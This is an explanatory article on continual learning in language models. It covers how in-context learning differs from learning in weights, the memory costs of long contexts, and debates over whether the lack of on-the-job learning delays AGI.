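# Continual learning as a proposed barrier to highly capable AI, and how it differs from in-context learning

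## What continual learning is and why language models lack it

Continual learning is a system's ability to keep improving from experience throughout its use without losing what it already knew. People do this without much thought, but language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly do not. For example, an editor might ask an assistant on Monday to tidy an interview transcript. The assistant cuts the speakers' hesitations, the editor explains that the magazine keeps them, and the assistant gets the rest of the transcript right. When the editor opens a new session on Tuesday with a new transcript, the assistant cuts the hesitations again.

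Dwarkesh Patel described a similar experience in a 2025 essay for his interview show, the Dwarkesh Podcast. When he wrote essays with a model, its first few paragraphs were poor. After he rewrote one and showed it the result, its next suggestions improved, but the model lost the improvement when the session ended. He still hires a person to rewrite his transcripts, although a model can technically do the job, because the person learns his preferences over time. Patel and many researchers consider models' inability to learn this way one of the main obstacles to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most cognitive work. Others think this limitation is smaller than it looks, or that developers can work around it.

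### Training, freezing and deployment

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random. During training, the network predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, and a program adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Developers then train the model further on worked examples and ratings of its answers, which turns it from a text predictor into a usable assistant. They then freeze the weights and release the model. After that, the documents the model reads and the preferences users ask it to remember do not change the weights, according to the Mint column *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*. Neither does praise or correction in a chat, as *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer in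 the magazine Transformer, points out.

Developers do release new versions. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era* (Kanan, Mundt and colleagues), the report of an October 2025 research seminar, describes retraining from scratch as the prevailing practice and calls it unsustainable. It is cheaper to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new material, and developers can mix in older text to protect what it already knows. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a recipe of this kind that let models of up to 10 billion weights absorb new text with almost no loss on the old. But with all of these methods the developer chooses the training material and the date, so an editor's remark to the model on Monday will probably not be included, and certainly not by Tuesday.

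A system can retain experience in three places, which Hou and colleagues compare by the resources they require and their reliability. Changing the weights takes the most resources and gives the steadiest recall. The context is the text and other input the model can attend to while producing its next output, including the conversation so far, and the context window is its maximum length. In-context learning is a change in behaviour that comes from the context, with no change to the weights, and it is what the editor saw on Monday. It is fast, but the context normally ends with the session, and a very long context dilutes the model's attention.

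External memory, the remaining place, holds notes, records or skills outside the model until software puts them into its context. It is part of the harness, the engineers' term for everything around the model, such as its prompt, memory, tools and control code. Chat products that seem to remember their users rely on external memory. Writing to it takes few resources and a person can read what it holds, but it helps only when the right entry is retrieved. If the harness had saved a note about hesitations on Monday and loaded it on Tuesday, the assistant might well have avoided the mistake.

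### A common formulation

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of whether agents (language models that act through tools over many steps) improve across a sequence of professional tasks, puts these possibilities into one equation:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights and s for whatever the system retains outside them. The experience e includes interactions, their results and any feedback that came with them. U is the update, the procedure that turns the old weights and stored state into new ones, and n counts the updates. Nothing in the equation requires both θ and s to change. For an agent with frozen weights it reduces to

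Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁)

so that all learning takes place in the stored state. The current context has no symbol of its own, which explains the trouble on Tuesday. During the session the context steers the model's output, but unless the harness saves something from it, the next session begins with the same θ and the same s as the last.

| System | Weights (θ) | Stored state (s) |
|---|---|---|
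| Chat session with no memory | Fixed | Fixed |
| Extra computation on one answer, with nothing saved | Fixed | Fixed |
| Agent that saves notes, past cases or reusable skills | Fixed | Changes |
| Classical continual learning in a neural network | Change | May hold old examples or estimates of which weights matter |
| Test-time training, with the adaptation kept | Change, unless the method adapts a separate memory | Changes if the method adapts a separate memory |
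| Agent that trains on its own attempts and also records them | Change | Changes |

*Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) describes an extreme case of learning through s alone. The paper trains a classifier once to work from labelled examples in its context, then keeps its weights fixed. As new classes arrive, the system adds a fixed number of examples per class, chosen at random, to a store. By default, it uses the whole store as context for each new question. It can then recognise classes that were not in the stream a step earlier.

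Test-time training updates some of a model's weights while it is in use, but some versions reset the weights after each input, so the changes don't last. Hou and colleagues count a change as learning after deployment only if it persists. A longer search may improve the answer to one question, but by this test the system has learned only if it retains something from the search that affects what it does later.

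### What continual learning would require

Continual learning research developed around a fairly narrow problem. In the classical setup, a network trains on one task after another, with little or no access to data from earlier tasks, and should end with low error on all of them. The network needs both plasticity, the ability to learn new things, and stability, the ability to retain old ones. These conflict because updates for a new task can disturb the weights that earlier tasks rely on. Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier abilities caused by training on new material.

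Acquiring and retaining are therefore the oldest requirements. Transfer between tasks is another, and *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) measures it in a way that suits any kind of update. The researchers take a system through K stages and test it on every stage after each update. They write R(i, j) for its accuracy on stage j after update i, with i = 0 for the untouched model. Two averages follow:

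Backward transfer = the average of R(K, k) − R(k, k) over stages k = 1 to K − 1

Forward transfer = the average of R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k) over stages k = 2 to K

Suppose a model scores 80% on reading contracts just after training on them, and 60% after the whole training sequence. Contracts then contribute −20 points to backward transfer, and a negative average across stages indicates forgetting. Forward transfer is measured on a stage before the model trains on it, and is positive when earlier stages have already taught the model something useful for that stage.

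What people already know helps them a great deal in learning new things (forward transfer), and new learning also does much to improve their grasp of what they already know. For example, a mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster and may come to understand the old ones better. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, the essay that gives this example, argues that language models are weakest at this cumulative kind of learning. Christopher Kanan made a related argument at the seminar. He thinks researchers should aim for the most retained competence and forward transfer per unit of computation, rather than try to minimise forgetting.

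A model should discard some old knowledge. Martin Mundt told the same seminar about a collection of books spanning 250 years, a period in which language and society change so much that parts of what a model learns become outdated. He concluded that current methods could not yet handle this adequately. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* sets out how the right response depends on the kind of change. With slow drift, as in companies' yearly financial filings, a learner should keep what stays true across the years and ignore the noise. With a discrete change, such as a corrected Wikipedia entry, it should rewrite that one belief and leave the rest alone. The paper's term for failing to do so is "catastrophic memorizing". A method that simply resists change would do well on tests of forgetting but fail to make such corrections.

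Another problem is the quality of the feedback. The editor made one remark, with no score and no practice problems. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that learning at a human level would require a system to collect its own training data from arbitrary new experiences and work out what problem it is trying to solve. In a comment on Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that models have poor sample efficiency, meaning that they learn little from each piece of experience. He added that they are worse than people at judging their own work, particularly when training rewards them for satisfying their own judgement. Greenblatt considers both weaknesses differences of degree and thinks both are shrinking.

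All of this also has to be affordable. The editor could not use a method that needed a major training run for every correction. Updating a large model's weights often, or differently for each user, is expensive and technically awkward. Checking the result is too. Participants in the seminar that Kanan and colleagues organised observed that evaluating a model can easily cost more than fine-tuning it.

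### Two definitions

People use "continual learning" in two senses and often switch between them. In the functional sense, it means that a system gets better with use. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* defines the term as increasing competence as the world changes, and it counts an edited prompt or a new memory entry as an update just as it does a change of weights. *Panini* (2026), which proposes a structured external memory, goes further and classes in-context learning as continual learning. That is a looser standard than the persistence test of Hou and colleagues.

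The other sense is defined by its mechanism, a change in the model's weights. Transformer describes learning as, at its core, what happens when a model updates its weights, and compares an assistant with a memory feature to the man in the film *Memento*, who cannot form memories and checks his tattoos instead. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) takes a similar position on agents that save notes and skills. The same frozen model reads the notes in every session, and any ability it gains from them is lost if they are removed.

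A system can meet either definition without meeting the other. An agent that saves good notes and does better work each week meets only the functional definition, while a model that adapts its weights to one input and then resets them meets only the mechanistic one. The word "learning" is also open to dispute. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for testing cognitive abilities, separates learning, the acquisition of knowledge, from memory, its maintenance over time. By that division, the assistant's failure on Tuesday was a failure of memory, since it had learned on Monday.

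By the mechanistic definition, today's language models lack continual learning once their developers freeze the weights. By the functional definition, the lack is an empirical finding, and better harnesses might remove it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that reconciling stability with plasticity does not strictly require continuing updates to the weights, but it also reports that current agents cannot reliably improve over long deployments. A growing memory store does not show that an agent is improving. The functional definition is more useful for deciding whether continual learning is a barrier, because the editor cares whether Tuesday's transcript comes out right. It also lets experiments investigate whether that requires changing the weights, which the mechanistic definition assumes.

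### Three meanings of "barrier"

The word "barrier" is also ambiguous. It can mean that AGI is impossible without continual learning, that AI has limited economic value without it, or that its absence delays AGI. Evidence for one of these claims may have little bearing on the others.

Some definitions of AGI rule out any system that lacks continual learning. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores models on a range of abilities and gives GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. Models of that time scored near zero on storing long-term memories, which the paper calls perhaps the most significant bottleneck. A system that cannot store anything new cannot get full marks on such a scale, however well it does elsewhere. It might still qualify under definitions based on the work a system can do, and Kanan noted at the seminar that many people already claim AGI on those terms. *What are the real problems of continual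 learning?* gives a reason to doubt the stronger claim that no system could reach general ability in practice without continual learning. A mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a language model does, but that does not prevent the model from producing new insights in the field.

In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel predicted that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He reasoned that models that cannot build up context cannot work as employees. He was answering Trenton Bricken, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who expected AI to automate white-collar tasks within five years even if progress stalled. Progress did not stall, so nobody can check either forecast directly.

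Estimates of the delay differ. In the same essay, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar role. One of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, replied with even odds by the end of 2028, reasoning that AI systems would by then be speeding up the research. In December 2025, Patel wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast that companies would probably release something called continual learning within a year, but that reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, agrees that continual learning is required but doesn't expect a long delay. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he lists it among the problems researchers must still solve before AGI, which he now expects in 2028 or 2029.

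## How in-context learning differs from learning in weights

An assistant can learn the editor's rule about hesitations by reading it or by training on it, and may handle the next transcript correctly either way. Reading leaves the rule in temporary data that the network uses, while training puts it in the weights. This difference affects how long the rule lasts, what the model can infer from it and what resources it takes to keep.

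### Attention and the key-value cache

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that rely on an operation called attention. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a small feed-forward network processes the result.

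For each token, attention works as follows:

1. The layer multiplies the token's vector by three matrices of weights, which gives three new vectors: a query, a key and a value.
2. It compares the token's query with its own key and with the key of every earlier token. Each comparison multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, so a closer match gives a higher score.
3. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Scores of 2 and 0, for example, become shares of 88% and 12%.
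4. The layer averages the values using those shares, passes the average through one more matrix and adds the result to the token's vector.

Steps 2 to 4 centre on one formula, in which q is the query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the keys and values, and aᵢ are the shares:

average = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where (a₁, …, aₙ) = softmax(q·k₁, …, q·kₙ)

Suppose the assistant is partway through Monday's transcript and reaches an "um". If training has produced suitable matrices, the query at that point matches keys from the editor's remark about hesitations. The remark's values then enter the calculation and make the model more likely to keep the word, without any change to the matrices.

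A model writes one token at a time. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its keys and values stay the same as the text grows. Software saves them in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at each step. For each new token, the model computes a new query, key and value, and reads the earlier keys and values from the cache. During a session, the cache holds what the model has taken in from its context.

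A longer context changes a model's input but not the function its weights define, as Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues point out in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026). They leave open whether computation within the context could have some of the same effects as updating the model, a possibility that theories of in-context learning explore.

The first large demonstration of in-context learning came in 2020, when Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. They placed a few worked examples in the context and asked for the next answer, with no further training. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) reports that GPT-3 beat the previous best results by 18 percentage points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, and by 3 points on TriviaQA, a trivia test. In a simpler example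 from the same paper, GPT-3 is given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

### In-context learning as inference about the task

Nobody had trained GPT-3 to learn from examples, and ordinary documents seldom consist of unrelated facts in a row. Xie and colleagues explain the ability through something that ordinary documents do have, a theme or format that runs from beginning to end. They call it a concept. A biography, for instance, tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that predicts such documents well must infer the concept from the opening lines, and it can apply the same skill to a prompt:

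p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The model in effect averages the predictions of every concept, weighted by each concept's probability given the prompt. Suppose that "state the nationality" has a 20% probability before any examples and "state the occupation" has 80%, and that each example is nine times as likely under the nationality concept. The odds for nationality rise from 1:4 to 9:4 after one example, and to 81:4, a probability of about 95%, after two. Updating probabilities by how well each hypothesis predicts the evidence is called Bayesian inference. Here it is implicit because the model never outputs the probabilities.

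Xie and colleagues prove that, as examples accumulate in the prompt, the model's predictions become as accurate as the task allows. The proof makes strong assumptions: the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, the model fits that text perfectly, and the prompt's concept belongs to the family that produced the training documents and is sufficiently distinct from the others. The examples therefore select something that the weights already encode, and the theorem doesn't show that context can replace learning in weights when a task is unlike anything in training.

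They also trained small models on artificial text of this kind. In-context learning appeared in both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, and it depended on the text having hidden concepts. Larger models learned better from context even when they predicted the training text no better than smaller ones, which the theory doesn't explain.

The theorem does not show that models treat arbitrary natural-language prompts this way, as *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out. Tests of real models have had mixed results. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared expected with observed changes in probability across five model families and found that larger and more capable models followed Bayes' rule more closely. Other researchers have found that models weight evidence by its position in the context, although under Bayes' rule the order of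 independent observations should not matter.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, directly compared models' in-context updates with Bayes' rule. In one setting, a model plays Twenty Questions about 40 animals. In the other, it identifies one of eight fictional protein classes from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt gives all the relevant probabilities, so the researchers can calculate the correct updates. Without reasoning modes, all five models tested departed substantially from Bayes' rule in both settings. By the end, they gave the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments did. Three of the models had reasoning modes, which let them write out intermediate steps, and with these on they came close to the exact probabilities in the simpler protein worlds.

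This result supports the Bayesian description of what models can do more than it supports the proposed mechanism. Xie and colleagues describe inference hidden within next-token prediction, but the models did badly when they had to answer without writing out their working, and well when they could calculate explicitly with Bayes' rule. The test also measures the probabilities a model reports, which may differ from those it uses in its ordinary predictions.

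### In-context learning as gradient descent

Another account likens in-context learning to gradient descent, the procedure that trains the weights. Gradient descent measures how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proved that a single attention layer can produce the same prediction as one such step.

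A small case shows why. Take the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a model with one weight, y = wx, that starts at w = 0. Half the summed squared error is

L(w) = ½[(w × 1 − 2)² + (w × 2 − 4)²]

Its gradient at w = 0 is (0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2 = −10. With a step size of 0.2, the new weight is 0 − 0.2 × (−10) = 2, so the model predicts 6 at x = 3.

Now leave the weight alone and put the two points in the context. The proof uses linear attention, which omits the softmax and uses the raw scores. Let each point's x be its key and its y be its value, let the new x be the query, and scale the result by 0.2:

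0.2 × [(3 × 1) × 2 + (3 × 2) × 4] = 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6

Both calculations add up the same products in a different order. Gradient descent first combines the two points into a weight and then multiplies by 3, while attention multiplies by 3 first and never forms a weight. The two methods agree even when the prediction is wrong. With a step size of 0.1, both would predict 3.

In a transformer, the attention matrices set the step size for gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues trained linear attention layers on many random regression problems and found that training produced a good step size. A trained layer had the same error as one step of gradient descent, and its weights matched their construction. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent because they learned to correct for the shape of the error surface. The researchers expect their findings to explain only a limited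 part of a complex process.

Evidence from language models justifies that caution. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) found that in-context learning behaves like gradient descent on the same examples, but also like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the answer of the most similar example. These two methods can give very different predictions. In the worked case, a nearest-neighbour classifier would predict 4 for x = 3, because the closest example is (2, 4). *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) found that patterns of internal activity differed between natural language, artificial grid worlds and tasks with a few examples, which suggests that models have no single mechanism for using context.

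Feedback in context may work through a similar process. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) studied prompts that contain earlier attempts along with their scores. They showed that attention can combine the attempts in proportion to their scores, much as a standard reinforcement learning method does when it updates weights. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions, but in the language models they tested, the scores shifted outputs towards the better attempts.

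Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, dropped the restriction to linear attention by asking what change in the weights would have the same effect as a given piece of context. Let a be the attention layer's output without that context, δ the amount the context adds, and W the first weight matrix of the feed-forward network that follows. The smallest change that does the job is

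ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

With single numbers in place of vectors, let W = 2, a = 1 and δ = 0.5. The context raises the output from 2 × 1 = 2 to 2 × 1.5 = 3. Adding 1 to W without the context also gives 3 × 1 = 3. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a similar result for the more complicated design of Google's Gemma models.

Learning from context is still not the same as training. The model never computes ΔW, which only describes a hypothetical network that would give the same output. The formula also holds for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that one can rewrite any series of additive changes as gradient descent on some measure of error, so part of the resemblance is just algebra. Their evidence that the changes correspond to real learning comes from linear regression, where fine-tuning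 on the same examples moved the weights in a similar direction.

The required change also depends on the token the model is processing. If a is 2 instead of 1 and the other numbers stay the same, W must rise by 0.5 rather than 1. In general, no single change to the weights exactly reproduces what a context does for every query. Dherin and colleagues found approximations by fitting one fixed change to as many as 100 queries, and in a one-layer model it worked nearly as well on queries outside that set. Turning a context into a lasting change therefore takes an extra fitting step, which a model does not perform when it reads the context.

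### What models infer from context and from fine-tuning

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that a model often draws different conclusions from a text in its context than from fine-tuning on the same text. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts that could not have been in its training data, either by fine-tuning it for 200 to 1,000 steps or by placing the documents in its context. They then asked it questions whose answers followed from the facts but were not stated in that form in any document.

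| Material and test | Training set | After fine-tuning | In context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional celebrities: name the person from the description | 3,600 examples, with the tested people's names always first | Near zero | Near the maximum |
| Comparisons of nonsense objects, reversed | 100 comparisons, each in 10 examples | Lower | Somewhat higher |
| Syllogisms about nonsense objects | 69 examples | Above chance | Much higher |
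| A hierarchy of 110 categories under invented names | 2,200 documents of 4 to 20 sentences | Above chance on reversed facts | Higher on reversals and syllogisms, almost no gain on categories known from a single fact |

In the celebrity test, the fine-tuned model had to choose the correct name from four options. It scored near zero, although guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. Whatever the description, it tended to pick names that had appeared as answers during training. A model that had the same statements in its context could use them in either direction.

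Fine-tuning did better when the facts belonged to a larger structure, though in-context learning still outperformed it. For example, a model that trains on both "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" has a second way to infer that eagles are birds.

The researchers then used in-context learning to improve fine-tuning. They had a model read the training documents and write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, which they added to the training set. Fine-tuning on the larger set matched or beat in-context learning in many of the tests. The weights could therefore support the missing inferences, but fine-tuning on the original sentences alone did not produce them. This suggests that a system that learns in its weights would benefit from working through new material before training on it, though this takes more computation.

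The advantage of in-context learning also has limits. On some tests, including the syllogisms, a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse with the material in context than after fine-tuning on it. In a preliminary experiment on an invented mathematical procedure, in-context learning worked better when there were few examples. As the number of examples grew, its results hardly changed, while fine-tuning continued to improve. If that pattern holds more widely, in-context learning is better for a handful of corrections, but a model would learn more from months of practice by updating its weights. But Lampinen and colleagues tested only one family of models, from 2024.

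### The cost of keeping six months of work

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour et al., 2026) describes context and weights as complementary, partly because different experiences compete for space in the context window, and weights use none of that space. The table extends this comparison.

| Property | Learning in context | Learning in weights |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Until the session ends, unless software saves the text or the cache | Until later training alters it |
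| Capacity | The context window | A fixed set of weights, which everything else the model knows also uses |
| Cost per use | Rises with the length of the context | Nothing beyond the normal cost of running the model |
| Speed | Ready for the next token | Requires training first |
| Reversibility | Delete the text | Restore an earlier copy, or remove weights that were trained separately |
| Compression | Ordinary attention keeps a separate entry for each token | Many examples alter the same weights, so individual details blur |

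The loss of persistence affects the consistency of a model's answers as well as its memory of facts. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film's rating passing different thresholds, and checked whether the answers contradicted each other. When they asked each question in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and test produced contradictions in more than half the cases. Within a single chat, where the models could see their earlier answers, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for the smaller Gemma 4.

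Some researchers think that six months of work could fit in a model's context. The cost depends largely on the cache. Meta's Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, has 80 layers, and in each layer it stores eight keys and eight values per token. Each of these is a vector of 128 numbers, and each number takes two bytes:

80 × (8 + 8) × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB per token

Assume that an employee's reading, writing and conversation come to 100,000 tokens a day. Over 125 working days, that makes 12.5 million tokens:

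12,500,000 × 0.33 MB ≈ 4.1 million MB, or about 4 TB

The cache is about 30 times the size of the model, whose 70 billion weights take up 140 GB at two bytes each. A window of one million tokens would be full after ten working days. Ordinary attention also has to read the entire cache for each token the model generates. Hardware that could read 8 TB a second would need half a second per token just for this.

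The text itself is far smaller and would take about 50 MB for six months, at four bytes a token. Software can store the text and rebuild the cache when necessary, but the model must then process all 12.5 million tokens again. External memory avoids this by loading only the parts that seem relevant.

Training compresses text much more severely than the cache does. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the 70B model has less than a tenth of a bit of storage in its weights per training token, compared with about 2.6 million bits per token in its cache. The weights cannot hold a transcript of the training text. They mostly retain what recurs, whereas a cache keeps even a single remark on a Monday morning exactly.

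Newer designs shrink the cache. Llama 3 70B already shares each key and value among eight queries. Without this sharing, the six months would take about 33 TB. DeepSeek's V3 model goes further by compressing a token's keys and values into one shorter vector. It stores 576 numbers in each of 61 layers, which comes to about 70 KB per token, or roughly 0.9 TB for the six months. In other models, most layers attend only to the most recent stretch of text, so only a few layers need a full cache.

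Sparse attention mainly reduces how much of the cache the model reads for each new token. In DeepSeek's V3.2, from 2025, a small scoring component selects 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one, and the main attention calculation uses only those. The model must still store the whole cache, because any token might be relevant later, and it misses a detail if the scoring component doesn't select the tokens that contain it.

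Linear attention removes this growth. As Dherin and colleagues show, it can add the product of each token's key and value to a running total of fixed size. In the worked example, the total is 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10, and multiplying it by the query and the step size gives 3 × 10 × 0.2 = 6, as before. But the single point (1, 10) would produce the same total, so the original examples can't be recovered from it. Compressing the context this way therefore introduces one of the main weaknesses of storing information in weights.

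A model may use a long context poorly even when the cache fits in memory. Lampinen and colleagues found that material in a long context interfered with other material, and for their largest datasets they supplied only one document in eight. When they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, accuracy in context dropped markedly, although the statements had the same logical structure. They suspect that models use a long context less well when its contents are unfamiliar, but they did not test this systematically. If they are right, it would be a serious problem for an assistant in a new job, where much of what it has to learn is a company's own names and conventions.

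Errors can also build up long before a context window is full. In the Twenty Questions experiment by Filbry and colleagues, the context held only a short list of questions and answers. Without reasoning, the models' probabilities strayed far from Bayes' rule after a few questions, while the best model with reasoning stayed mostly consistent for up to ten. In the simpler protein worlds, the models that reasoned stayed close to the correct answer however many of the six experiments they had seen. The amount of evidence mattered less there than whether the model could reason before answering, so a larger window alone may do little for a model that has to answer at once.

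## The view that models must learn from their own deployment

Patel has made the best-known case that a model must learn from the work it does after release. His first essay, from June 2025, was mostly about the limits of prompts. By June 2026 he was putting more weight on how little data most kinds of work provide. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him a few months after the first essay, according to Transformer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the problem was easier than it seemed.

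### Practice and correction

Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, drew on more than a hundred hours he had spent building small tools that used models to rewrite transcripts, choose clips to post and help write essays for his show. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at these tasks, although short, self-contained language tasks should suit a language model well. It bothered him more that the models did not improve with use. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things, thinking about what the audience liked and changing how they worked. He concluded that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve with practice, and that raw intelligence matters less.

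A user can try to pass on the same lessons by improving the prompt. Patel compares this to a strange way of teaching the saxophone. The teacher sends a student away at her first mistake and writes instructions based on what went wrong. The next student reads them, tries to play Charlie Parker and fails, so the teacher revises the instructions for the student after that. No child would learn this way, because learning to play means blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Patel went further in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, arguing that even an endless line of students who left notes for each other could not produce a text that let a beginner play well on the first try.

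The analogy is most convincing for skills that are hard to put into words, such as breath control, and less so for rules that are easy to write down, such as a magazine's rule about hesitations. The students in the analogy are also all beginners, whereas a model starts each session with everything it learned in training. In that respect, the model is more like an experienced saxophonist reading notes before playing with an unfamiliar band. The analogy therefore supports Patel's view only to the extent that learning a new job is like learning the instrument rather than the band's arrangements.

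Patel's evidence from office work is anecdotal. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, condenses long sessions into summaries, and Patel found that it often undid an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it. He expects summaries to do worse outside software, where less of the relevant experience is text. But a better summary would have included the reason, so this example doesn't necessarily show a limit on what written notes can do.

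Developers can also train a model through reinforcement learning, in which it practises a task and is rewarded for successful attempts. Patel objected that someone would have to build a separate practice environment for each part of an editor's job. In his reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) essay, Greenblatt thought reinforcement learning could be much closer to how people learn, which he described as noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. He guessed that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would fix Patel's transcripts, and that nobody had yet made this an easy-to-use feature.

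Greenblatt also doubted that an inability to learn on the job was what held models back on most useful tasks. At the time, models could not match what a human software engineer could do in three hours. A person learns relatively little about a new workplace in three hours, so much of that gap must have had other causes.

### Training skills in advance

In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel wrote that AI companies were spending money to scale up reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check scores each attempt. A supply chain of firms had grown up to build the practice environments, where models learn skills such as navigating a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, because they could pick up Excel as a new employee does, and that if they won't,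 AGI is not close.

Patel illustrated the problem with training each skill separately by describing a dinner conversation. A biologist said that her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thinks this reply missed what makes people valuable, which is that the biologist's laboratory doesn't have to build a separate training pipeline for each small task, such as learning how it prepares slides. He thinks every job involves many such judgements a day, and that they vary between workplaces and even from day to day.

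Patel considers the reply that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but says people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to a company. This concession weakens his dilemma, because a developer that expected models to learn on the job within a few years could still sensibly teach them Excel in advance. Customers would benefit immediately, and no copy would have to learn it again.

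Another reply is that AI systems could solve the problem themselves. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI could first become superhuman at AI research inside a data centre, then produce a learning algorithm that needs far less data, so nobody would have to collect millions of examples of every job. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century. He adds that a company that expected this would not put effort into teaching its models PowerPoint.

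Neither answer is conclusive. A system might be able to design a learning algorithm without being able to learn as a child does. Teaching a model to use PowerPoint also brings in revenue, which a company needs whatever it believes about automated research.

### Work that cannot be rehearsed

Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, published in June 2026, begins by discussing why models had improved much more slowly at operating ordinary computer programs than at coding or mathematics, even though success, such as ordering the right item, is just as easy to check. Patel argues that for models to improve at it quickly, a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a model can attempt it many times in parallel from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project, but Amazon would detect and block them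 if they all practised on its checkout page.

Developers can build copies of popular websites for models to practise on, and Patel expects this to become easy once models write better code. He also gives other reasons for the slow progress, including a shortage of visual training data, so the case does not isolate the effect of grindability. But it suggests why some work will remain difficult. A model cannot rerun an election a thousand times with one speech changed to measure that speech's effect. Building a business or winning a court case has the same problem, and the result may take months or years. A system that learns from such work has to learn a lot from each experience.

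Training on rehearsable tasks might still produce a general ability to plan, recover from errors and learn quickly in new situations. Patel says AI companies are betting on this, and he calls it an open empirical question. His evidence against it is thin, and comes from Amodei telling him that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when it has to use long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks may not prepare a model for long projects. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark, which was about context length, not moving from one kind of work to another.

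### The sample-efficiency argument

How much a model learns from each example is the subject of another essay from June 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Assuming 16 waking hours a day, that gives by adulthood

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

Patel rounds this to 200 million tokens and compares it with the tens to hundreds of trillions that the leading models train on. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens has had 100,000 times as much data as the person, and one trained on 200 trillion has had a million times as much. He finds a smaller gap in driving. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, and even if the previous 16 years of physical experience count as training, self-driving cars have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

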